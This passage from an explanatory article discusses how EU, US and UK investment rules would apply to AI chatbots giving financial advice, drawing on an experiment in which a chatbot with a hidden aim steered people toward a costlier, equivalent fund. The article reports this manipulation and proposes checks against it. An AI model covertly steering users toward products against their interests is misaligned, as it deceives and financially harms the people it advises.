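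The EU's investment law, MiFID II, goes further. A chatbot that uses a person's circumstances to recommend a particular fund would generally be giving investment advice. The firm behind it must then act in the client's best interests, manage conflicts of interest, assess suitability and consider whether an equivalent product would meet the client's needs. MiFID II also forbids firms from paying staff to recommend one product when another would serve the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that a similar limit applies to programming an AI to favour a product.

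In the United States, brokers can't satisfy Regulation Best Interest through disclosure alone. The Securities and Exchange Commission has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products is not in a retail customer's best interest. A broker's chatbot that behaved like the one in the experiment would probably violate the regulation.

Britain's FCA has asked AI providers for clearer disclaimers, but the fund experiment gives little reason to expect disclaimers to protect people from a chatbot with a hidden aim. In a statement from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg argues that providers should have to align AI advice with customers' interests and back this up with monitoring and audits.

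Greubel and colleagues also propose that a firm shouldn't recommend a product without recording a client-specific reason if another product offers the same benefits and always pays at least as much after fees. This check would catch the worse fund in their experiment, and perhaps some expensive S&P 500 trackers. It wouldn't stop a chatbot from recommending Apple to everyone, because no equivalent product is always better than Apple shares.
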